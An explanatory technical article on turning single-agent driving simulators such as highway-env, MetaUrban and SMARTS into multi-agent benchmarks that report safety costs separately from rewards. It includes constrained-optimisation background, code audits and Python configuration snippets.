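# Turning single-agent driving simulators into multi-agent benchmarks with safety costs

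## What safe multi-agent reinforcement learning needs from a driving simulator

In reinforcement learning, a program improves its behaviour by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several such programs in a shared environment, and safe multi-agent reinforcement learning also limits the danger they may cause. Driving is an obvious application because vehicles share a road and one vehicle's mistake can injure people in another. Researchers use simulators because an untrained driving program crashes often.

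Developers built many driving simulators around a single learning car, and these simulators often record a crash only as a lower score. Researchers who want to test safe multi-agent algorithms therefore adapt existing software, including the open-source simulators highway-env, MetaDrive and CARLA. Because of how the algorithms work, the adapted simulator has to put more vehicles under learned control and report danger as a number separate from the score.

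### From one learning car to two

In a driving simulator, a car might have to turn left across a junction. Several times a second, its control program receives an observation containing the positions and speeds of the car and nearby vehicles. The program then picks an action, such as braking or accelerating, using a policy, which is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. The simulator advances the traffic by a short time and returns a reward, perhaps a small positive number for progress and a large negative one for a crash. The interval between two decisions is a policy step. An episode runs from the starting position until the car clears the junction, crashes or runs out of time.

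*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard definitions for comparing policies. A trajectory consists of the states and actions of one episode, and its return is the sum of the rewards along it. The better of two policies has the higher expected return. Training alternates between estimating a policy's expected return from experience and changing the policy to increase it.

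So far the other traffic consists of background vehicles, which are part of the environment and follow the simulator's fixed rules or replay recorded data. If the car pulls out in front of one of them at a given distance and speed, the odds of a crash stay the same throughout training.

Suppose a second policy now learns to drive the car approaching the junction from the right. Early in training the second car brakes erratically, and the first car's policy learns to wait. Thousands of episodes later the second car has learned to yield, and waiting only wastes time. The first policy shifts towards going, which changes which actions earn the second the most reward, and so on. This is called non-stationarity, meaning that the same action in the same situation no longer has the same consequences. Zheng and Gu (2024), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Bilevel Optimization in Autonomous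 Driving*, treat it as a central difficulty for learning to coordinate. Limited sight makes it worse. As Du, Gou and Cai (2025) point out in *Scalable Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent System*, an agent that cannot observe the others in effect treats them as part of the environment, and it then no longer has enough information to predict what comes next.

With several learning agents, safety also depends on how their decisions combine. *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two cars that both decide to cross an unprotected junction, neither aware of the other. Each decision would be harmless alone. A good crash record against background vehicles is therefore weak evidence about how two learned policies will behave when they meet.

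### The constrained Markov game

The usual mathematical model for this situation is the constrained Markov game. In a Markov game, several agents act at once in a shared state, and the current state and all their actions determine the probabilities of the next state. The constrained version adds costs and limits on them. *Provably Efficient Generalized Lagrangian Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) traces the constrained version to work by Altman and Shwartz in 2000.

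In the form that Gu and colleagues use, all agents share one reward $R$, and the aim is a joint policy $\pi$ (one policy for each agent, taken together) that maximises

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t,\mathbf{a}_t)\Big],$$

where $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, $\mathbf{a}_t$ is the list of all agents' actions, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Each agent $i$ also has a safety cost $C^i$, and its expected discounted total must stay within a cost limit $d^i$:

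$$J_C^i(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t C^i(s_t,a_t^i)\Big]\le d^i\quad\text{for every agent } i.$$

An agent may have several costs, each with its own limit. Zheng and Gu's driving version also gives each car its own reward, which arguably fits traffic better than a shared reward, since people in different cars are rarely going to the same place.

The cost limit is a design choice, and it applies to the average cost per episode. Suppose a crash costs 1 and ends the episode. Without discounting, a limit of 0.05 permits a crash in one episode out of twenty. With discounting, a crash's contribution to the total also depends on when it happens. If $\gamma=0.99$, a crash a hundred steps into the episode adds only about 0.37.

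In the formula above, an agent's cost at a given step depends on the state and that agent's own action, so other agents' actions affect it only through later states. Gu and colleagues defend this with the example of a car that runs a red light and disrupts traffic, creating a hazard that other cars meet a little later. But whether two cars collide within a single step depends on what both of them do in that step. Zheng and Gu write each car's cost as a function of both cars' actions, which is more accurate for a simulator that checks for contact after moving the vehicles.

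Other papers set one limit for the whole team. *Actor-Critic Algorithms for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses constraints common to all agents. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, by Wang, Fang and colleagues, computes a cost for each agent and holds the sum to a single budget. A team limit can allow behaviour that individual limits would forbid. If one car runs up a cost of 2 and another a cost of 0, the pair stays within a team limit of 2, but the first car exceeds an individual limit of 1.

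A cost defined only for the whole team causes a further problem, which *SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) illustrates with three robots carrying a large load towards an obstacle. One robot should push sideways while the other two keep going, but penalising all three equally produces conflicting corrections and a deadlock, because the shared penalty doesn't show whose action influenced the violation. *SafeDiSTL* instead divides the cost according to how strongly each robot's action affected the violation, which raised the rate of safe success in the transport task to between 1.6 and 5.1 times that of constrained baselines. The method needs differentiable dynamics, meaning a simulation that lets one calculate how a small change in an action alters everything afterwards, and few driving simulators supply that. Recording a cost for each vehicle is the safer choice for a benchmark,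 because users can add individual costs into a team cost but can't recover them from a total.

### Why a crash penalty is not a limit

According to *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a common safety term in driving rewards is a negative number that the designer picks by hand. For example, *A Safety-Oriented Self-Learning Algorithm for Autonomous Driving* (2024) sets −5 for a collision and +10 for reaching the target, alongside terms for progress and speed.

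If we ignore the progress and speed terms and assume that a collision ends the trip, a car that stays put scores 0. A car that sets off and arrives with probability $p$ scores $10p-5(1-p)$ on average, which is positive whenever $p$ exceeds one third. A policy that crashes on six trips out of ten therefore scores higher than one that never moves. This tolerance for crashes is an unintended result of the ratio of two coefficients. Knox and colleagues recommend this kind of calculation. They find the level of risk at which a risky option and a safe one have the same expected reward, and compare it with the risk people would accept. They reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, and most of the reward functions failed this check and two others.

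A larger penalty makes crashes count for more relative to speed, but it does not set an acceptable level of crashes. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give a toy problem in which no penalty produces the right answer. The task is to minimise $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$, subject to $\sin x\le\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ lies between 0 and 1. The solution is $x=\arcsin\epsilon$, exactly at the limit. If a penalty replaces the limit, the task becomes minimising $\cos x+k\sin x$. For any $k$ below 1 the minimum is at $\pi/2$, which breaks the limit. For any $k$ above 1 it is at 0, which meets the limit but makes $\cos x$ larger than it needs to be. No value of $k$ gives $\arcsin\epsilon$. The equivalent at the junction would be a car that either barges through or never leaves the line, whatever penalty the designer tries.

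The example is built to make a fixed penalty fail, and real driving problems may be easier. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a suitable fixed coefficient does exist in convex problems, though finding it can take many training runs. They also accept penalties for soft preferences (passenger comfort might be one), and they warn that a policy can satisfy a constraint in training and break it on new data. A stated limit adds a claim that others can check. Every reader of the paper can see when a limit is raised from 0.05 to 0.10, whereas lowering a penalty coefficient can pass for routine tuning.

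### How a multiplier enforces the limit

Many safe learning algorithms enforce the limit with a Lagrange multiplier, a weight $\lambda$ on the cost that training adjusts as it goes. The policy maximises reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, and after each round of training the weight changes by

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\big(0,\ \lambda_k+\eta\,(J_C-d)\big),$$

where $J_C$ is the measured average cost, $d$ is the limit and $\eta$ is a step size. Suppose the simulator charges 1 for every step that a car spends too close to another, and the limit is 2 per episode. With $\eta=0.1$ and a starting weight of 0, an invented training run might look like this.

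| Training round | Average episode cost | Cost minus limit | Multiplier after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1 | −1 | 1.0 |

The weight rises as long as the cost exceeds the limit, even while the cost is falling, and drops once the cost is below the limit. Ramirez and colleagues observe that a fixed penalty is the special case of this method with $\eta=0$, where the weight never changes. But on their toy problem, the method found the right answer only with a damped version of the update.

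The simulator has to report the cost separately from the reward because the update compares the measured cost with a limit. An algorithm that receives only a single score that mixes reward and cost can't make that comparison. A developer who adds a cost channel should also check whether the reward still includes the old crash penalty, because if it does, each crash counts twice.

### MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian

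Much of the demand for suitable environments began with two algorithms that Gu and colleagues published together in 2021. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls one of them, MACPO, the first safe multi-agent algorithm that needs no model of its environment. That seems overstated, given the 2019 actor-critic work. Gu and colleagues claimed only that their algorithms were the first of this kind to work well on hard continuous-control tasks.

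MACPO (multi-agent constrained policy optimisation) updates the agents one after another in random order. Each agent looks for the policy change that most improves the shared reward, given the changes earlier agents made. Its own estimated costs must stay within their limits, and its new policy must stay close to the old one. If approximation errors still produce a policy that breaks a limit, a recovery step reduces the cost and ignores the reward. MAPPO-Lagrangian also updates the agents one after another, but it replaces the constrained search with a multiplier for each cost of each agent, which is simpler and needs less computation.

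The paper proves that reward never falls and costs stay within their limits at every iteration, but only for an idealised procedure that starts from a safe policy. Du and colleagues add that the proof assumes known value functions, which the algorithm has to estimate in practice. The 2022 review notes that MAPPO-Lagrangian does not guarantee hard constraints.

In the experiments, both algorithms brought safety costs to zero or almost zero, while three methods without constraints heavily violated the limits. One of those three, HAPPO, matched or beat every other method's reward on every task, so a ranking by reward alone would have put an unsafe method first.

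Gu and colleagues found no public benchmark for safe multi-agent learning, so they built two. In both, different agents control different body parts of a simulated robot. One task adds a cost of 1 whenever the robot comes within 1.8 metres of a wall or falls over. Neither benchmark contains roads, although their motivating examples came from traffic.

Both algorithms need the same data at every step. The published pseudocode stores each agent's observation, action and next observation, together with the shared reward. It leaves the cost out of that list, yet a few lines later it computes a cost advantage for each agent, an estimate of how much more cost an action leads to than the policy's average from the same state. The standard calculation starts from

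$$c_t^i+\gamma V_C^i(s_{t+1})-V_C^i(s_t),$$

where $c_t^i$ is the cost that agent $i$ has just incurred and $V_C^i$ is a neural network's estimate of its future cost. Without $c_t^i$ at each step the calculation cannot start. A crash count at the end of the episode is a poor substitute, because it does not show which decisions came before the danger. Both algorithms also train one shared estimate of future reward from the state of the whole scene, which a simulator can supply directly or a developer can approximate by joining the vehicles' observations.

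### The minimum output

A usable benchmark therefore has to supply five things for every controlled vehicle at every policy step.

| Output | Example at the junction | Use in training |
|---|---|---|
| Observation, before and after the step | Own speed, positions of nearby vehicles | Input to the policy and to the estimates of future reward and cost |
| Action | Brake | Comparing how likely the old and the new policy are to choose it |
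| Reward | Progress towards the exit | Improving the driving |
| Cost | 1 if too close to another vehicle, otherwise 0 | Estimating future cost and checking the limit |
| Ending signal | This car has left the junction | Stopping those estimates at the end of the car's episode |

In a fully cooperative task, every vehicle can receive the same reward, but vehicles that finish at different times need separate ending signals. Zheng and Gu store two actions, two rewards and two costs for their pair of cars but only one ending signal, and their update ignores all future reward and cost once that signal is on. This works as long as both cars finish together. If the first car clears the junction while the second is still waiting to turn, switching the signal on cuts off the second car's future costs, and leaving it off means the update keeps estimating future reward and cost for a car that has left.

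## Checking what a simulator already provides

Before changing a simulator, a developer needs to know which of these five outputs it already supplies, and for which vehicles. It is better to find out by reading the function that advances the simulation by one policy step, and then running it, than by relying on the package's name or documentation. One package can contain environments that differ on every point, and documentation is unreliable. Both highway-env and MetaUrban, a simulator of city pavements, have pages describing a safety signal that the code shown beside them doesn't fully provide.

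### The audit

Four questions cover most of what matters.

1. How many vehicles can learned policies control at once?
2. Does each controlled vehicle get its own reward and its own ending signal?
3. Does every step return a safety cost, separate from the reward?
4. Does that cost cover every controlled vehicle, and every kind of event it is meant to cover?

Reading the code usually answers the first three questions. The fourth needs an experiment, because an existing cost may not cover every vehicle or hazard. The developer controls two cars, holds the first still, steers the second into an obstacle and prints everything the step returns. Then the cars swap roles. If the output shows a crash only when the first car crashes, the simulator checks only that car. Repeating the test with each kind of hazard (another vehicle, a kerb, a pedestrian) shows which events the cost covers.

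Training code can easily mistake a missing cost for a cost of zero, because many programs substitute 0 when they don't find an optional entry. If that happens with the cost, the Lagrange multiplier starts at 0 and never rises, and every policy appears to stay within its limit however often it crashes.

### The base class of highway-env

highway-env is a lightweight simulator of simplified roads, written in Python. The Farama Foundation, a non-profit organisation that looks after open-source software for reinforcement learning, maintains it. The package contains a motorway, a junction, a roundabout and several other scenes, and all of them build on one base class, whose code appears in the Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.envs.common.abstract*.

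In the August 2026 version, the step function first simulates the traffic until the next decision is due. By default, it runs 15 physics frames per second and allows one decision per second, so each policy step contains 15 frames. The function then returns an observation, a reward, a flag for whether the episode has reached a final state, a flag for whether it has run out of time, and a dictionary of extra data called `info`. The reward is one number and each flag is a single true or false, however many cars are under control.

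The class gives mixed evidence on the audit's first question. It keeps its controlled vehicles in a list of any length, but it also defines a shortcut, `vehicle`, for the first car in the list, and much of the remaining code uses that shortcut. The standard `info` contains the speed and crash status of only that first car, along with the action and, where an environment defines them, the separate components of the reward. If the second car crashes and the first does not, the `crashed` entry remains false.

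Other functions in the class make the same assumption. One replaces the driving behaviour of background traffic, but it applies to every vehicle except the first controlled car. Calling it with two learned cars on the road would replace the second with a background vehicle. Assigning a car to the `vehicle` shortcut also replaces the entire list of controlled cars with that one car.

The file includes a small wrapper for several agents. It replaces the single reward and final-state flag with separate values for each car, but it copies these from two entries in `info` that the base class never creates. The junction environment creates them, as the Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.envs.intersection_env* shows, but it doesn't add a safety cost. Its reward components include a collision entry, which is the closest thing to a cost, but the code averages it over the controlled cars.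 If one of two cars has crashed, the entry is 0.5, which doesn't identify the car that crashed.

In the motorway environment, the learning algorithm gets information about danger only through the reward. The Farama Foundation code computes a weighted sum of the reward components and can rescale it to run from 0 to 1. The documented weights are −1 for a collision, up to 0.4 for speed and up to 0.1 for keeping to the right, so rescaling maps −1 to 0 and 0.5 to 1. A slow car in the leftmost lane has a sum of 0 and receives about 0.67. A car that crashes at full speed in the rightmost lane has a sum of −0.5 and still receives a positive reward, about 0.33. When the rewards are added up over an episode, the total doesn't show whether a low score came from a crash or from a period of slow driving.

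None of this changed during 2026. The Farama Foundation's March version of the base class has the same step function and `info`. By August the developers had reworked the rendering settings and added an option for how background vehicles detect their neighbours, but they had still not added a cost method.

### The cost method that disappeared

Earlier versions of highway-env did have a cost method. An old copy of the documentation page *Make your own environment* lists a base-class method called `_cost`, described as a "constraint metric, for budgeted MDP". MDP stands for Markov decision process, the single-agent counterpart of a Markov game. In a budgeted MDP, the policy receives the cost limit as an input, so the user can change the limit after training. In the motorway environment of that time, the cost indicated whether a collision had occurred.

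Users had to pair the method with an alternative reward that left out the matching penalty, so that a crash was not counted twice. The old page is less clear about what the method returned, because the signature gives one number while the description mentions both the constraint signal and the alternative reward. Under either reading, the method could not return a separate cost for each vehicle.

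The copy is undated, but its step function returns four items instead of five. According to the Farama Foundation's *Release Notes* (2026), highway-env adopted a new interface in version 1.7, in November 2022, so the copy probably describes an older version. The March 2026 version of the same page, the Farama Foundation's *Make your own environment*, no longer lists `_cost` but lists a method that returns the components of the reward. The release notes go back to March 2021 and don't list the removal. They list a multi-objective version of the motorway environment in August 2022, and the developers may have come to see reward components as a replacement for `_cost`.

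Reward components can only partly replace a separate safety cost. A developer can read a collision entry from `info` and treat it as a cost, but the same entry also counts toward the reward unless the developer sets its weight to zero. The components cover only what the designer chose to reward, so close approaches between cars are missing unless someone adds them.

When someone revives an old project, an environment with its own `_cost` method may still load under the current version, because Python lets a class define methods that nothing calls. Since the removal, however, the base class never runs that method. If the training program fills in missing costs with 0, the experiment will run without an error message and the results will show perfect safety.

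### The two-way road

The description of one environment still depends on the old method. In the two-way environment, the controlled car follows slower vehicles along a road with oncoming traffic and can overtake by moving into the opposite lane. The Farama Foundation's documentation page *Two Way* describes the conflict between progress and safety as "implemented by a reward signal and a constraint signal". The release notes list this page among the additions of July 2026, after the method had disappeared.

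The Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.envs.two_way_env* returns no constraint signal. Its default settings include `left_lane_constraint`, set to 1, but nothing in the file uses it. The reward gives up to 0.8 for speed and 0.2 for choosing the left lane, which oncoming vehicles use. A car at top speed therefore earns 0.8 per step on its own side of the road and 1.0 on the wrong side. The collision setting is 0 and has no matching reward component, so a crash carries no penalty beyond ending the episode.

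The environment probably comes from *Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space* (Carrara, Laroche and colleagues, 2019), and its constraint was probably meant to work as it does there. That paper uses highway-env for a task that closely matches this description, and one of its authors, Edouard Leurent, is also the first author of the work it cites for the simulator. The car can change lane, speed up, slow down or do nothing, and the reward is proportional to its speed. The cost is $1/H$ for every step in the opposite lane, where $H$ is the number of steps in the episode, so the total is the fraction of the episode spent in that lane. With $H=20$, each such step adds 0.05, and a limit of 0.2 allows four of them.

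Carrara and colleagues trained one policy to work with any cost limit and then varied the limit. When they set it to zero, the policy still had an expected cost of about 0.1, meaning it spent roughly a tenth of the episode in the wrong lane. They attributed this to approximations in how the algorithm estimated future cost. If they had reported only a combined score, nobody could have seen that the policy was exceeding its limit.

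A developer can rebuild most of their task from the current code, because the base class copies the unweighted reward components into `info`. The left-lane component equals 1 when the car's target lane is the one with oncoming traffic, and 0 when it is the car's own lane. Setting the weight of this component to zero removes it from the reward but leaves it in `info`:

```
H = 20
env = gym.make("two-way-v0",
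               config={"left_lane_reward": 0},
               max_episode_steps=H)
env.reset()
_, reward, _, _, info = env.step(action)
cost = info["rewards"]["left_lane_reward"] / H
```

The episode length must be set externally because the environment has no time limit. The component uses the car's target lane, so the cost starts when the car decides to overtake, slightly before it crosses the line. The task is still single-agent because the environment assigns its one car to the `vehicle` shortcut.

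### Why the gaps exist

The programming interface partly explains this. highway-env follows Gymnasium, a widely used standard for connecting learning algorithms to environments, which defines the five items that the step function returns. These include a single reward but no separate cost. Developers can put a cost into `info`, but the standard doesn't specify its name or whether it is a single number or one per vehicle, and ordinary training programs ignore it. A cost in `info` is therefore easy to add, but it can easily be lost in a later version, as happened with `_cost`.

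Several functions in highway-env's base class exist to help one car plan ahead. They copy the whole scene and change the behaviour or intended route of the other vehicles, so that the planner can try its options against a guess about what those vehicles will do. One function removes distant vehicles from the copy to save computation. This approach makes sense when the other vehicles follow rules that the planner can imitate, but when several cars are learning, there is no fixed rule to put in the copy.

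The designers also deliberately kept safety measures such as following distance out of the reward. The Farama Foundation documentation says the reward should be "as simple and straightforward as possible", usually a speed term and a collision term. In its example, a good policy should learn to leave a gap because the car in front might brake at any moment, so the reward doesn't need a term for the gap. This is a reasonable way to study whether careful driving emerges from simple goals. However, a constrained algorithm can only limit a quantity that the environment measures, and designers who take this approach have little reason to make the simulator report unsafe gaps.

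Researchers working on safe multi-agent algorithms could instead test them on the robot benchmarks of Gu and colleagues, such as Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo. Safety-Gymnasium, a later collection of safe-learning tasks that also centres on simulated robots, extends the Gymnasium interface so that the step function returns the cost separately from the reward. The availability of these environments probably reduced the pressure on developers of driving simulators to add a cost channel. But two agents moving the legs of one robot can't stand in for two drivers with different destinations, so people adapt driving simulators.

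### Simulators that already have more

SMARTS, an open-source driving simulator from Huawei, already supports several controlled vehicles and provides part of a safety cost. Its step function takes a dictionary with an action for each named agent and returns observations, rewards and end signals in the same form. Cars can also finish at different times. In the version for RLlib, a library of training algorithms, a car gets one last observation on the step when it finishes and needs no actions after that, so a pair of cars doesn't have to share a single end signal.

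SMARTS also has a wrapper that calculates eleven costs, including collisions, leaving the road, driving the wrong way, exceeding the speed limit and the gap between vehicles. The word "cost" is broader here than in constrained learning, because the list also includes the number of steps taken and the distance left to the destination. These two measure efficiency, so a developer who added up all eleven would also penalize cars for being slow.

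The wrapper uses the costs for evaluation. It keeps a record for each agent and turns the records into a score, while the step function still returns the usual five items. The driving formula in SMARTS (2023) gives each agent

$$0.25(1-D)+0.25(1-T)+0.25(1-E)+0.25(1-V),$$

where $D$ is the remaining distance, $T$ the time taken, $E$ a measure of how far the driving departs from a human style and $V$ a measure of rule violations, each between 0 and 1. The formula combines safety and progress into one number again. Breaking the rules as badly as $V$ allows loses a car 0.25, exactly as much as making no progress towards its destination.

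This formula also switches off the collision, off-road and gap costs. Two cars with $D=0$, $T=0.4$, $E=0.2$ and $V=0$ both score 0.85, even if one scraped another vehicle on the way. A collision can lower the score only indirectly, for instance by stopping the car short of its destination. So someone who finds a collision cost in the SMARTS documentation still has to check that the chosen formula turns it on, and then pass the value to the training algorithm at every step.

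MetaUrban has the opposite strengths. It simulates vehicles that travel along city pavements among pedestrians and obstacles. MetaUrban's *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information* explains that every step puts a cost into `info["cost"]`, which a constrained algorithm can use directly. (MetaDrive, the driving simulator whose design MetaUrban largely follows, also returns a cost this way.) The reward, cost and termination functions each take a vehicle's identifier, so it would be fairly easy to compute a separate cost for each vehicle. But that alone doesn't show that the environment controls several vehicles, and the example on the page passes in one action and gets one reward back.

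The fourth question of the audit reveals a more serious gap. The page lists a cost of 1 each for hitting a vehicle, a human or an object, but the cost function printed below the list never checks for a human. It checks, in order, whether the vehicle has left the road, hit a vehicle or hit an object. A vehicle that hits a pedestrian and does nothing else wrong would lose reward and could end its episode, but its safety cost for the step would be 0.

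The printed cost function belongs to one environment class, whose name suggests static scenes, and other classes may replace it. The only way to find out whether hitting a pedestrian incurs a cost in the chosen environment is to cause such a collision deliberately. If it doesn't, users can easily substitute their own cost function with the missing check added. They might also change the order of the checks, because the function stops at the first one that succeeds. A vehicle that leaves the road and hits another vehicle in the same step therefore receives only the cost for leaving the road.

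The MetaUrban page is also inconsistent about whether collisions end an episode. According to its description of the reward, they don't, but a later list of events that end an episode includes them. In the code, each kind of collision has a setting that determines whether it ends the episode, so the audit has to record these settings as well as the name of the environment.

| Environment | Controlled vehicles | Reward and ending for each vehicle | Safety cost |
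|---|---|---|---|
| highway-env, base class | A list, but the standard `info` covers only the first | No | None |
| highway-env, multi-agent junction | Two by default | Yes, inside `info` | None |
| highway-env, two-way road | One | Not applicable | None, although the documentation describes one |
| SMARTS | Several, each with a name | Yes | Calculated for each agent, for evaluation |
| MetaUrban, printed example | One | Functions take a vehicle identifier | Returned at each step; the printed function omits pedestrians |

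Newer simulators such as GPUDrive and PufferDrive are built for speed. They run large numbers of controlled vehicles through scenes rebuilt from recorded traffic, so researchers can collect far more driving experience in a day than older software allowed. They treat each vehicle as an agent with its own reward, so they easily pass the first half of the audit. They also detect collisions and departures from the road, but their usual training set-ups subtract penalties for these events from the reward, as highway-env does. A developer still has to return the events as a separate cost and remove the matching penalties from the reward. That is much less work than adding a second learned driver to software built for one, though a constrained algorithm also has to run fast enough to benefit from the simulator's speed.

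### Recording the version

An audit applies to only one version of a simulator, because its behaviour can change substantially even when the list of outputs stays the same. In highway-env, for example, many roads consist of several connected segments. As the Farama Foundation's *Neighbour vehicles* explains, before version 1.12 a vehicle searched for neighbours only on its current segment, so it missed a car just beyond the boundary, even one directly ahead. According to the release notes, this made background vehicles more likely to crash than they should have been.

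Version 1.12, released in July 2026, corrected the search but left the correction off by default in the base class. New environment names, such as `intersection-v2` for the junction, use the corrected search. Two researchers with the same package can therefore train policies in different traffic if they choose different names for what looks like the same junction. If the cost counts every collision involving a controlled car, some of the cost under the old name comes from background cars that failed to detect what was in front of them. A cost limit that suited the old traffic may be too high for the new traffic.

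A month later, version 1.12.1 fixed another junction-code fault, which in rare cases removed controlled vehicles. A removed vehicle can't hit anything, so any safety cost based on its collisions would have stayed at zero.

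## Putting several vehicles under learned control

highway-env needs three changes to its configuration before it can train several cars at once. The Farama Foundation's *The Multi-Agent setting* gives them in order: raise the number of controlled vehicles, make the environment accept an action for each car, and make it return an observation for each car. A half-finished configuration often runs without an error message, so it helps to know what each setting does alone.

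### The three settings

Setting `controlled_vehicles` to 2 adds a second car to the environment's list, but `env.step(action)` still sends the action only to the first. The environment builds the second car from a class designed to take commands, which lacks the rule that makes background vehicles brake for slower traffic. Without commands, the car holds its lane and target speed and drives into anything in its way. Only the first car is learning at this stage, although the renderer draws both in the green that marks controlled vehicles.

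The second setting changes the action type to `MultiAgentAction`, so `env.step` takes a tuple of actions. The Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.envs.common.action* shows that the environment pairs actions with cars in order and stops at the end of the shorter list. If the tuple has one action for two cars, the environment raises no error and the second car again gets no command.

The third setting, `MultiAgentObservation`, returns a tuple of observations. The usual observation for one car is a table with a row for the car itself and, by default, four rows for other vehicles nearby. The documented training loop gets an action from the policy for each item in the tuple. If the developer forgets this setting, the loop goes through the rows of the first car's table instead and produces five actions. The environment ignores the last three, and the second car's action is based only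 on the row for the vehicle closest to the first car. A network that takes a whole table as input will normally fail with an error, but one that processes vehicles row by row may not.

All three settings belong in the same configuration and take effect at the next reset, when the environment ties each action and observation to a particular car. The documentation's example of the third setting omits the first, and its printed output is a tuple containing a single observation.

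The multi-agent junction has all three, but it lacks some of the settings that make the single-car junction work. In the single-car version, a policy can choose a target speed of 0, 4.5 or 9 metres per second. The multi-agent version omits this list, so its cars use the vehicle class's default speeds, which suit a motorway and don't include zero, so the cars can't stop to give way.

The observations have a similar fault. The single-car junction scales positions to a range of 100 metres in each direction. The multi-agent version omits this range, so the Farama Foundation code calculates one as if the road ran straight along the x axis. It limits the y range to one lane width per lane on the current road and clips larger values to that limit. On a one-lane approach from the south, a car 40 metres from the junction therefore gets the same y value as a car 10 metres away.

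Both faults disappear if the developer copies the single-car settings into the multi-agent configuration:

```
from highway_env.envs.intersection_env import IntersectionEnv

single = IntersectionEnv.default_config()
config = {
    "controlled_vehicles": 2,
    "action": {"type": "MultiAgentAction",
               "action_config": single["action"]},
    "observation": {"type": "MultiAgentObservation",
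                    "observation_config": single["observation"]},
}
env = gym.make("intersection-multi-agent-v0", config=config)
```

### Separate rewards and endings

The two cars now have their own observations and actions, but they still share one reward. The documented loop stores a separate experience for each car and records the same reward in both. At the junction, this shared reward is the average of the individual rewards.

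Suppose the first car is crossing at 8 metres per second when the second hits a background vehicle and slows to 6. The Farama Foundation code gives a car a reward of −5 for a crash, plus a speed reward that rises from 0 at 7 metres per second to a maximum of 1 at 9. The first car earns 0.5 and the second −5, but the loop gives the policy their average, −2.25, as the reward for both cars' actions.

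The base class comes with a small wrapper, `MultiAgentWrapper`, that replaces the average with the individual values from `info`. The returned values for this step are as follows.

| Returned value | Without the wrapper | With the wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | One table per car | One table per car |
| Reward | −2.25 | (0.5, −5) |
| Final-state flag | True | (False, True) |
| Time-limit flag | False | False |
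| `info["crashed"]` | False | False |
| `info["agents_rewards"]` | (0.5, −5) | (0.5, −5) |
| `info["agents_terminated"]` | (False, True) | (False, True) |

The junction environment computes the last two entries for each controlled car. It calculates the car's reward and marks the car as finished if it has crashed or has travelled 25 metres along an exit road.

The wrapper breaks the documented loop, which runs `while not (done or truncated)`. Python treats any non-empty tuple as true, even `(False, False)`, so the loop stops after the first step of every episode.

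Replacing the condition with `any` or `all` doesn't fully solve this. The junction ends an episode when any controlled car crashes or when all of them have arrived, and the wrapper throws that decision away. If the second car had arrived safely instead of crashing, the wrapper would have returned the same `(False, True)`, although the episode should then continue. A loop that uses `any` stops when the first car arrives, and a loop that uses `all` keeps going after a crash. A replacement wrapper can keep both kinds of information:

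```
class PerCarStep(gym.Wrapper):
    def step(self, actions):
        obs, _, ended, timed_out, info = self.env.step(actions)
        info["episode_over"] = ended or timed_out
        return (obs, info["agents_rewards"],
                info["agents_terminated"], timed_out, info)
```

RLlib, the library of training algorithms that SMARTS also supports, makes this distinction in its interface. Ray's *MultiAgentEnv API* requires an ending signal for each agent and another, named `__all__`, for the whole environment.

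The junction has three registered multi-agent versions. According to the Farama Foundation's *Intersection*, version 1 includes the standard wrapper. Version 2 has the corrected neighbour search, but its entry doesn't mention the wrapper, so a developer should check whether this version returns the reward as one number or a tuple before adding a wrapper.

Other environments may not supply the entries. The documentation demonstrates its multi-agent settings on the motorway, but an older copy of the Farama Foundation motorway code never creates `agents_rewards` and uses only the first car to compute the reward and decide when the episode ends. Adding the wrapper there causes an error. Leaving it off is worse, because training runs normally while the second car learns from a reward based on the first car's speed, lane and crashes, so the second car can hit a background vehicle without changing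 the reward.

In the Farama Foundation merging environment, too, an episode ends only when the first car crashes or passes the 370-metre mark. The Farama Foundation racetrack has a `controlled_vehicles` setting, but so does the motorway, so the setting is little evidence that each car gets its own reward. In any environment, the developer can take one step and check whether `"agents_rewards" in info` is true. If it isn't, the junction's code is a reasonable template, since it has a separate function that takes a vehicle as an argument and calculates its reward.

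### Starting positions and routes

A simulation with two learned cars tests multi-agent safety only if the cars can get in each other's way, and the default starting positions don't guarantee this. The motorway code divides its 50 background vehicles among the controlled cars. With two controlled cars, it places the first car, then 25 background vehicles, then the second car and the other 25 background vehicles. It places each new vehicle ahead of the earlier ones, so the two learned cars start far apart and may never meet. Lowering `vehicles_count` brings them closer together.

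Each of the first four controlled cars starts on a different arm of the junction, on average about 35 metres from the crossing, at 10 metres per second. Starting positions vary randomly with a standard deviation of 5 metres, so two cars typically reach the crossing less than a second apart. This timing suits a safety test, but the routes do not, because every controlled car has the western arm as its default destination. The first car comes from the south and turns left to reach it, while the second starts on the western arm and so has to return to the road it came from.

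No lane allows a U-turn inside the junction, so the second car has to leave by another exit first, and the arrival check accepts any exit. If the route planner sends it right, towards the south, the two cars' paths never cross. The two turning lanes curve around the same centre and stay one lane width apart. Setting the destination to `None` draws a random one for each car, but the second car can still draw its own arm. It is safer to assign the routes after each reset:

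```
obs, info = env.reset()
cars = env.unwrapped.controlled_vehicles
for car, destination in zip(cars, ["o2", "o3"]):
    car.plan_route_to(destination)
```

The first car now drives from south to north and the second from west to east, so they have to settle who goes first.

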